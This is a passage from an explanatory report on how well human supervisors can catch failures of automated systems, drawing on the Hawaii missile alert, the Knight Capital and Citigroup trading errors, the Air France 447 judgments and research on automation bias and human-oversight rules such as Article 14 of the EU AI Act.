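The person at the agency would usually also know more than someone at a station. A disc jockey might have stopped the zombie message because it was absurd, but had no way to tell whether a missile was heading for Hawaii. Station staff who receive a plausible alert from an official source can do little except trust it or telephone the agency, and the call may not get through. Thousands of people tried to reach 911 in Minot on the day of the derailment, and in Hawaii some calls to the emergency agency failed because its lines were congested.

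It therefore makes sense to have a person approve the alert where it begins and let stations relay it automatically. This works only if the stations' equipment is reliable and can recognise who sent the alert. The agency also needs a way to send an alert when its second officer is unavailable, or its own control room could have the same problem as Minot.

### What changed afterwards

Hawaii began requiring two officers to approve every test and live alert. It also prepared a correction message, ensured supervisors would know about future drills in advance, and suspended missile drills while it investigated. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

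The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general recommended that alert software be required to have preview and cancel functions, and that its suppliers train the officials who use it, according to Military Times' *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations to prevent mistakes* (2018). A preview would help someone who had chosen the wrong message, but it probably would not have stopped the officer in Hawaii, who believed the message was true.

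The FCC spent years urging stations to secure their equipment voluntarily, including in an email in 2020 and public notices in 2022 and 2025, but many didn't. In the national EAS test of October 2023, about 23% of the equipment was running outdated software or no longer received regular updates. REC Networks, a radio advocacy group, had already found 730 servers that exposed the login page of one brand of EAS device to the public internet.

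In June 2026 the FCC required stations to take three precautions within 60 days of the order's publication in the Federal Register. They must replace default passwords with strong ones or an equally secure alternative, install security updates promptly, and put the equipment behind a firewall or similar barrier. The rules cover studio links as well as EAS devices, so they address the weakness that intruders exploited in 2025. The FCC estimates that the rules will cost about 25,800 broadcasters and cable and satellite providers at most $26 million a year in total, or roughly $1,000 each.

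The FCC dropped a broader 2022 proposal that would have made broadcasters write cybersecurity plans and report break-ins. It also kept a rule that lets a station operate for 60 days with defective EAS equipment, because several broadcasters and suppliers said repairs can take that long. An unattended station with defective equipment may have no machine or person to relay a warning.

Another proposal would make stations reject any internet alert without a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent it. Since 2018 they have had to reject alerts with invalid signatures, but they may still broadcast alerts with no signature. The main risk is that equipment would reject a real warning. In the 2023 test, 23 of 20,682 participants, about one in 900, reported a problem with the signature. This is encouraging, but the test was planned and used a single federal message, so it is weak evidence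 about alerts from state systems that don't use FEMA's gateway.

A signature shows where an alert came from, but not whether it is true. A signature check would have passed the false Hawaii alert, because an authorised agency sent it through the proper gateway. It would not have stopped the 2025 hijackings either, because the false tones arrived as ordinary programme audio.

Signatures are harder to add to the daisy chain, because stations would have to send them as sound. An FCC advisory group calculated in 2018 that a typical signature would add 8.6 seconds to the time needed to process an alert. If every relay added that much, four relays would add about 34 seconds, which would matter little for an ammonia cloud but a lot for an earthquake. Stations would also need internet access to update their lists of trusted senders, but the daisy chain is most useful when the internet is down.

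## Can a person stop a faulty trading program in time?

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program and lost more than $460 million. People noticed the strange trading within minutes, so most of the delay came after the first signs of trouble. Hawaii's emergency agency took a similar time, 38 minutes, to correct its false missile alert.

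### The eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. Some of its orders went through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case, traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

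The old code ran a function called Power Peg. It sent small orders and counted the shares traded so it could stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

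In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a setting that switches a function on. An order carrying the flag would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

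When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive this information. SMARS sent millions of orders for 212 customer orders, producing more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and covering over 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades for each customer order, at a rate of nearly 1,500 a second.

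### Ninety-seven emails

Knight's staff could have found the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. At about 8:01, some orders for early trading reached SMARS and caused an error. An internal system began emailing a group of employees, and the emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording was also hard to interpret. An employee who remembered that Knight had retired Power Peg years before might have found "disabled" reassuring, and a newer employee might never have heard of the program. A better alarm would have identified the server with the old code and gone to one person who had to respond before trading began.

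The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made these emails part of its system monitoring. Staff would still have had to find out why a long-unused function was producing errors, but they would have had almost an hour and a half to do so. Of the six conditions for effective supervision, the staff had plenty of time but lacked attention and probably understanding.

### A limit that stopped nothing

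When Knight's systems could not match a trade to the unfilled part of a customer's order, they put the resulting position in a holding account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account. By the time it stopped the program, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short (sold shares it did not own) about $3.15 billion in 74 others. If these positions had all built up in the holding account at a steady rate, the account would have grown by

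$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

and passed its limit in less than a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would have taken about eight seconds.

Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, so the limit worked only if a person compared it with the account's position and acted. Knight's main monitoring tool made this difficult because it gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, which the person watching had to remember. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate during the failure.

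Senior staff noticed a large position growing in the account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from because the account held positions from several sources. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies when losses passed a limit, but Knight had never built one for SMARS.

### Forty-five minutes

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the head of the New York Stock Exchange said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Some Knight employees also sent managers alarmed messages. Traders at other firms were baffled that nobody at Knight used a kill function, a control that cancels a program's outstanding orders and stops new ones.

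Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. The new code had gone live that morning, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a sensible guess, since a fault that appears just after an update is often caused by it. But orders were still arriving with the reused flag, and those seven servers started Power Peg too.

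The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, particularly on when to disconnect a faulty system. It did not explain how Knight finally stopped the orders.

A rule about when to disconnect SMARS would have made the task much easier. The staff had to understand the fault to repair the program, but to disconnect it they only had to know that it was sending orders it should not send, which they could have known within a few minutes. An operator can likewise switch off a transmitter without understanding what is wrong with it. Disconnecting a trading program leaves customers' orders unfilled, and the firm still holds whatever it has already bought. An employee without clear instructions may therefore prefer to look for a repair first, especially if they expect to find one soon.

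### What an earlier stop would have saved

Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute, using the firm's first estimate. Knight Capital later reported trading losses of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million including related costs. The average changes little:

$457.6 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

The table shows what an earlier stop would have saved at that constant rate. The last column uses a different assumption, explained below.

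| Program stopped after | Loss at a constant rate | Saving at a constant rate | Loss if it grew with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $447 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $407 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $305 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $458 million | none | $458 million |

Assuming a constant rate probably understates the value of an early stop. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading on the exchange was only 12% above its recent average in the first minute. By the third minute it was more than double that average, and it peaked at 9:58.

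The loss also depended on how much Knight had to sell afterwards. Its buying had pushed many prices up, and according to Popper, it seems to have lost money when it sold the shares back at lower prices. If a position twice as large moves the price twice as far, selling it loses four times as much money. The figures in the last column are based on this assumption and on a position that grew steadily. The actual loss grew less regularly, because some stocks are much easier to sell than others.

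On either assumption, a person who stopped the program after 15 minutes would have saved at least two-thirds of the money. Fifteen minutes is slow by the standards of electronic trading, but Knight might then have survived on its own. Instead, it had to raise $400 million from investors within days, and it merged with another trading firm the following year. It also paid $12 million to settle the regulator's charges (SEC, 2013).

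### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Knight's staff saw the symptoms of a fault but could not identify it. At Citigroup in London ten years later, the fault was a simple typing error, but the trader did not realise anything was wrong until about ten minutes into live trading.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The tool that usually helped to build such a basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system. It had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth $7,684.40:

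58 million × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined Citigroup £27.8 million, gives the basket's value as $444 billion, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

The trader did check the amount. The price feed for the field that normally showed the order's value had failed, so the system used a price of −1. The field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader looked only at the one with the expected number. This reliance on a single automated figure resembles automation bias.

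### Seven hundred and eleven warnings

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens to read them all. The warnings were either "hard blocks", which a trader could not override, or "soft blocks", which a trader could. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks, reports 65 hard blocks, which leaves 646 soft ones. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

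The most useful warning was that the whole basket exceeded $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price data, even a trader who read all 711 lines would not have found the basket's total value.

A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK", so poor layout can't explain the whole mistake. The trader had already checked one figure and may have treated this box as a formality, much as the officer in Hawaii confirmed an alert that seemed correct.

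Citigroup had reason to suspect that its traders were not reading these boxes. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders in Europe had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. Three months later, another trader on the same desk closed a box containing an accurate warning about price limits, and the orders then traded much more slowly than intended. The trader said the box appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

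People learn to ignore alarms in these conditions. But the PRA does not give the share of earlier warnings that were false or the number that traders overrode, so readers can't tell how unusual this override was. A bank could find out by recording each override and whether the order turned out to be wrong.

Traders could also loosen some limits without permission. On another Citigroup system, which gave clients automatic price quotes, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. They did not have the required approval and did not know they needed it.

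### What the automatic controls caught

The hard blocks and later controls prevented most of the sale. The table shows the basket's path through Citigroup's systems. The figures come from the regulators and are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
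| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped $255 billion before it reached the algorithm, but the remainder was more than 3,000 times the intended sale. The hard blocks checked each stock separately and allowed up to $2 billion of each. Citigroup's New York desk had also used a hard block on the total since 2013, but the London desk had none. Such a block would have cancelled the entire basket. The bank added one in London 11 days after the error.

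Some of the protection was accidental. The trading system rejected its seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. One of the controls that suspended orders had also been weakened. It paused trading in a stock if the price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years.

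### The people who were watching

Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed the sale. The first usually watched the bank's own algorithmic orders, but its staff were on scheduled leave that morning and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. At 8:48, eight minutes before the sale began, it handed its monitoring over to a desk that normally looked after clients' orders.

That desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order above $25 million. Its monitoring screen showed that they all came from one trader. The person covering did not raise the alarm. As European share prices fell and clients asked why, the desk's staff telephoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. They learned that Citigroup was involved only after the trader had cancelled the order.

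The bank had set up the second team in 2018 to meet the regulatory requirement for independent real-time monitoring. The team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the sale had ended. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The two teams had enough monitors between them, but their supervision was nominal for this error. The first team had the information but did not recognise it, and the second had lost most of the information before anyone could look at it.

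The trader found the mistake by chance. At 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly, the trader looked at the desk's overall position. It should have shown holdings worth $1.075 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30. The sale cost Citigroup $48 million. Within five minutes of the sale's start, an index of European shares fell by just over 4%.

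Cancelling took about three and a half minutes once the trader had noticed the problem. If someone had telephoned the trader at 8:57 and cancelling had taken just as long, the sale would have lasted less than four minutes instead of nearly fourteen.

### How the two failures differed

The unwanted positions built up at broadly similar speeds, about $150 million a minute at Knight and $100 million a minute at Citigroup. Citigroup's failure was shorter mainly because the trader who noticed it recognised the order, knew what it should have been and could cancel it. Knight's staff saw positions from an unknown source and had to search for the cause in software that few of them may have remembered.

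The two firms therefore needed different help. Knight's staff already knew that something was wrong, so a list of 711 warnings would not have helped them. They needed permission to disconnect SMARS and a quick way to do it. Citigroup's trader could stop the order but first needed a reason to look at it again. One large, correct total displayed before any other warning might have been enough, although the trader's response to the second box makes this uncertain.

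Faster staff would have helped at both firms, but they could not have replaced automatic limits. If Knight's staff had stopped the program in three and a half minutes, the time the trader took after noticing the error, the firm would still have lost about $36 million at its average rate of loss.

### People did stop both

Citigroup's trader prevented a much larger loss by cancelling the basket. Orders worth $24.6 billion were still free to trade at that point, and the algorithm would have continued selling for the rest of the day. The trader had time to intervene before most of the shares were sold because the algorithm sold gradually.

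People also stopped an earlier failure at Citigroup, but late. In May 2021 one of the bank's programs began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single company's shares. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's support staff asked a trading desk for approval and cancelled the order by hand, finishing by 14:45. By then the program had sent 1,066,493 orders:

1,066,493 orders ÷ 600 orders per second ≈ 30 minutes

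If the program sent orders at a steady rate, it had been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed, and it sent about 60% of its orders after that. The bank's own monitors did not notice, because a software bug had switched off the control that would have alerted them. Bainbridge wanted alarms on alarms because an alarm can fail in this way.

How useful a person can be depends on how long they have to act. In these cases, some opportunities to intervene lasted years and others less than a minute.

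| Opportunity | Time available |
|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after moving its counter | About 7 years |
| Review Citigroup's 15% price threshold | About 26 months |
| Start monitoring overrides after the 2020 audit | About 21 months |
| Check that all eight Knight servers had the new code | Up to 5 days |
| Investigate the 97 emails | 89 minutes |
| Cancel Citigroup's sale before most of it traded | Probably hours |
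| Stop Knight's holding account at its $2 million limit | Seconds at most |

Human judgement was fast enough for every task except the last. The SEC thought a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the event. A computer could also compare the code on eight servers, but a person had to decide that the comparison was worth making and ask whether old code was safe to leave in place.

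In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not use the incident to consider whether other programs could send bad orders for different reasons. An automatic limit can't do that kind of review, but a firm has months to do it.

A person also has time to review an order that a machine has already stopped. At Citigroup, suspended orders stayed on hold until staff released them. But the person needs to understand why the machine stopped the order. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for being too large. Citigroup's staff saw only the first rejection, split the purchase into smaller orders and sent one for 2 million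 shares with no price limit. Without the matching sale, that order pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

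## Why do rules keep naming supervisors who lack control?

The officer in Hawaii, the trader at Citigroup and the copilot on Air France 447 each made a visible mistake shortly before the harm, so they are easy to blame. The managers, engineers and regulators who shaped their choices had mostly acted months or years earlier. People may then hold the nearest operator responsible for a failure even though that person had only limited control over the system, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

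Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation while the operator takes the blame. It can form without anyone intending it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led operators to conclude that too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

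The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. Her complaint is that the public account stopped with them.

The pattern did not appear after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Its display showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians were not blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault, and the technicians had no sign of trouble except their patients' pain. Both reasons are plausible, but she compares only a few accidents, which differed in many other ways.

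### What the autopilot cases show

Elish and Hwang argue that as automation took over more of the flying, responsibility for accidents stayed with pilots. Courts and regulators fitted autopilots into existing liability law with little disruption.

The court cases support the second claim better than the first. In *Brouse*, the court based its decision on the pilot's lookout even though the autopilot was flying. But in *Klein* and the 1981 case, the pilots had chosen to leave the autopilot off. The others who might have been at fault in both cases were air traffic controllers, so the courts weren't choosing between a person and a machine. *Nelson* concerned the airline's liability, not a pilot's. These cases show that courts paid close attention to what pilots did, but not that they regularly blamed pilots for things beyond their control. The airline or the government often paid the damages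 anyway.

Manufacturers' good record in court is just as ambiguous. Courts may favour them, crashes may destroy the evidence or autopilots may seldom cause accidents.

Elish and Hwang's evidence from accident investigations is more suggestive. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. Investigators named pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. Yet the fuel gauge had not worked properly, and supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it used.

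Pilot or crew error was also the official cause of most accidents to American carriers between 1978 and 1990, while cockpits were becoming more automated. This doesn't prove that investigators were shifting blame onto crews, because crew error's share also rises when accidents from other causes fall faster. If automation and better equipment cut accidents from mechanical failure from 50 a year to 10, and accidents from crew error from 50 to 30, crew error's share would rise from 50% to 75% even if investigators judged crews exactly as before.

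Elish and Hwang suggest that pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot, and that people tend to overestimate machines. Both may be true, but a handful of lawsuits isn't enough to test either one.

### The Air France 447 judgment

American news reports on the 2012 investigation focused on the pilots' errors. CNN, for example, mentioned the known problem with the speed sensors only in the second half of its story, according to Elish. The French courts reached a very different conclusion 14 years later.

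Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they appealed the acquittal ten days after the verdict.

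On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). A separate list, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), sets out four faults by Airbus:

- It had not added a cockpit message explaining the failure in its first seconds.
- It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
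- It had classed the sensor failure as "major" instead of "dangerous", which kept regulators from ordering corrective action or grounding the aircraft.
- It had been slow to inform airlines about the problem.

The court also found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and had not learned enough from similar incidents the crews reported in 2008 and 2009. It called each company's contribution to the crash indirect but certain.

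Both courts found that the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about whether those mistakes had caused the crash. The companies argued that the pilots' errors were the real cause. The appeal court treated those errors as part of a longer chain of causes. On that view, the relevant question is what the crew would have done with better warnings and training.

The presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against" the pilots, although the court did not rule out that they had made errors, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The judge's statement is generous, since 13 other crews had lost their airspeed readings and stayed within safe limits. But the pilots were dead and not on trial, so the court did not have to decide how much they were to blame.

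The conviction is not final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announces an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and notes that the ruling contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France also said it would appeal. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the judgment and said it was unacceptable to blame the pilots alone.

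The legal outcome so far is therefore nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone. But it came 17 years after the crash, which fits Elish's suggestion that operators are most exposed to blame soon after an accident. Each company's fine is less than €1,000 per death. No executive was on trial, and the father of one victim wanted prison sentences for those in charge at the time, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). French law makes it easier to convict a company than an individual of causing a death indirectly, because ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company but an individual must have committed a more serious fault.

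On 28 September 2026, a Paris court convicted another airline, Spain's Swiftair, over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people, and imposed the same maximum fine. According to Sahel Intelligence's *Crash d'Air Algérie* (2026), ice had blocked pressure sensors, which made the aircraft cut its engine power automatically, and the crew did not respond properly before it stalled. The court found that the captain had not had an adequate skills check and that the crew had flown too few refresher flights after a period of inactivity. Swiftair could still appeal at the time of the verdict.

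### Who bore the consequences elsewhere?

The table adds the cases from Hawaii and the two trading firms. It also includes a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, because that case fits Elish's argument unusually well.

| Failure | Person nearest to it | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Pilots died; the press stressed their errors | Both companies convicted, with appeals announced |
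| Hawaii missile alert | Officer dismissed | Head of the agency resigned |
| Knight Capital | No penalty in the SEC's order | $12 million penalty, after a loss of more than $460 million |
| Citigroup's basket | No penalty in the regulators' notices | £61.6 million in fines from two British regulators |
| Uber test car | Safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation | Prosecutors did not charge the company |

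The Uber car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its emergency braking was disabled in autonomous mode. The safety driver was there to compensate for such failures, but she was looking down shortly before the crash, and police said she had been streaming a television programme. She had some control and used it badly, but it is still striking that nobody else was prosecuted.

In Hawaii, the officer also had real control, since one click sent the alert. But the agency's misleading recording and poorly designed menu made the mistake more likely. Dismissing the officer removed someone who had made a serious mistake, while requiring a second approval also protected the public from later mistakes by other officers. The head of the agency lost his job too, so the blame didn't fall only on the officer.

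Knight and Citigroup mostly don't fit the pattern. Financial rules make the firm responsible for having adequate controls, so the regulators didn't need to find one guilty employee. The FCC similarly fined station owners for an operator's inattention. In these industries, the person watching the machine is often not the party that answers to the regulator. Official notices don't cover every penalty, though, because a firm can dismiss a trader or withhold a bonus without a regulator reporting it.

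### Whom do people blame in experiments?

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked members of the public about imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver killed a pedestrian. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

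That result supports Elish's argument in the cases where it matters most. Supervision usually fails because the machine does something wrong and the person doesn't correct it, so both have made a mistake. If jurors react the same way, they may be too lenient towards the machine's maker.

However, Liu and Du's *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022) found that people tend to blame automation and its creators more than they blame humans for comparable crashes. The two findings may be compatible, because judging a machine that caused a crash is different from dividing blame between a machine and the person who should have stopped it.

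Both studies used short descriptions of invented crashes, so participants learned immediately who made which mistake. A newspaper reader may hear about the driver on the first day and the software fault months later. The experiments may therefore miss the effect of timing that Elish describes.

### Other reasons to name a person

A rule that names a supervisor is easy to write and enforce. An inspector can check a licence or a duty roster in minutes, but would need a realistic test to find out whether the supervisor could stop a failure. Lawmakers may also want a supervisor for reasons other than stopping failures. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a person might have in an automated system. The examples in the table are illustrative.

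| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch and fix mistakes | Operator who reduces a transmitter's power |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Pilot after the autopilot disconnects |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Official who explains a refused benefit |
| Dignitary | Treat those affected with respect | Judge who hears a defendant before sentencing |
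| Accountability | Answer for harm | Pilot in command |
| Stand-in | Show that someone is involved, or represent human values | Official who signs a computer's decision |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Trader who must enter orders by hand |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a job | Worker kept on after automation |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Broker who explains a rejected order |

Only the first two roles require the person to prevent or correct a technical failure as it happens. Under the options exchange's manual-entry rule, for example, the person at the keyboard was not a safety check, but the delay still had a purpose.

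Someone can also answer for harm without being able to intervene at the last moment. An airline's chief executive can't take the controls but can pay for more simulator training, and holding the executive responsible gives them a reason to do so. Punishing an operator who had no control at any stage gives nobody a useful reason to act differently, unless it leads the operator to refuse the job.

Pilots have long been expected to reassure the public as part of their role. Elish and Hwang report that after the Second World War, airlines advertised their pilots' skill and sense of responsibility, and adopted military-style uniforms and nautical ranks such as captain. This reassurance was largely honest because passengers had good reason to want a skilled pilot on board, but it would be misleading if the person in uniform could not help.

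Another reason is to protect jobs, as the broadcasting unions' objections to remote control suggested. According to the Social Science Research Council, unions and labour advocates see current laws that require human involvement as a vital protection against job loss. Protecting employment is a legitimate political aim, but if the stated reason for a rule is safety, the public may think it protects them from accidents when it mainly delays job losses.

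People also handle situations that designers did not foresee. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a driver who has never seen a kangaroo but will still steer around one at night. They warn against simply giving people and machines the tasks each does best, an approach that dates to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Combining a person and a machine creates a new system with its own problems, including poor handovers. They therefore want policymakers to regulate the combined system.

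Finally, a regulator may keep a person because nobody has yet shown that the machine can work without one. EASA's caution about single-pilot flying is an example. This argument is strong while evidence is missing but should weaken as reliable evidence arrives. A rule adopted for this reason ought to specify what evidence would end it, or it may remain in force long after people have forgotten its purpose.

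Organisations may add or remove human reviewers to change which rules apply to them, whether or not this improves decisions. A company may add a token reviewer to escape European data protection rules. Crootof and colleagues note that the United States National Security Agency reportedly minimised human review of surveillance material because it thought that analysis by machine alone would not legally count as a "search".

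### Can a supervisor make a bad system easier to adopt?

Ben Green, who studies government uses of algorithms, argues that nominal supervision can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, while others protected officials' discretion or required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame that person.

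A human decision-maker can make an algorithm acceptable to a court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and said that the score could not determine the sentence. These restrictions protect defendants only if judges can discount a score when they can't examine how it was calculated.

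The strongest reply to Green is that weak oversight may still be better than none. Unlike someone watching a trading program, a benefits official may have days to review a case and can hear from the applicant. Even a reviewer who catches only one mistake in five helps the people whose cases are corrected. If an agency would use the algorithm anyway, removing the reviewer leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

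The reply depends on that "anyway". Suppose an algorithm would cause 1,000 more wrong decisions a year than the process it replaces, and a reviewer would catch 20% of them. If the agency has a 50% chance of adopting it without a reviewer and an 80% chance with one, the expected numbers of extra wrong decisions are:

Without a reviewer: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500

With a reviewer: 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 640

The reviewer catches mistakes, but requiring one makes the overall result worse because the agency is more likely to adopt a bad system. With these chances of adoption, the reviewer would have to catch more than 37.5% of the mistakes to reduce the expected harm. If the requirement doesn't affect adoption, any reviewer who corrects more mistakes than they introduce is an improvement.

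Green's survey covers what policies require, so it can't show how often an oversight clause persuades an agency to adopt an algorithm. His remedy doesn't depend on knowing this. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could proceed. This would take time and money, and agencies might produce paperwork instead of good evidence. But it would put the burden of proof on the organisation that chooses the system rather than the official who has to work with it.

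### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as appropriate, to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

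These requirements address information, understanding and authority more directly than the old broadcasting mandate did. The reference to automation bias is a weaker remedy, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Article 14 also sets no general limit on how quickly a person must be able to notice or correct a failure. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check will be independent only if both people look at more than the machine's suggested match.

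The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products.

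## Which measures made human supervisors more effective?

In experiments, several measures have made people better at catching a machine's failures, but most of these experiments tested students within a single day. Airlines use similar measures on every flight, but their effect on accidents is much harder to establish. The evidence for a measure is good if studies found that people who had it caught or corrected more failures than people who didn't, and that the gain lasted or carried over to real work.

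### Giving the task back for a while

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators should control the plant by hand for part of each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a similar idea in a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while an automatic system looked after the engine.

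In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes and then gave it back. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. The remaining participants left the task automated throughout.

All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups caught significantly more. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would have lasted until the next day.

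It is also unclear why the method worked. People who had just run the engine task may have remembered better what to look for. Or the interruption may have broken their habit of dividing their attention in a fixed way, which would fit the earlier finding that people monitored better when the automation's reliability kept changing. A group with a different interruption would have helped separate these explanations.

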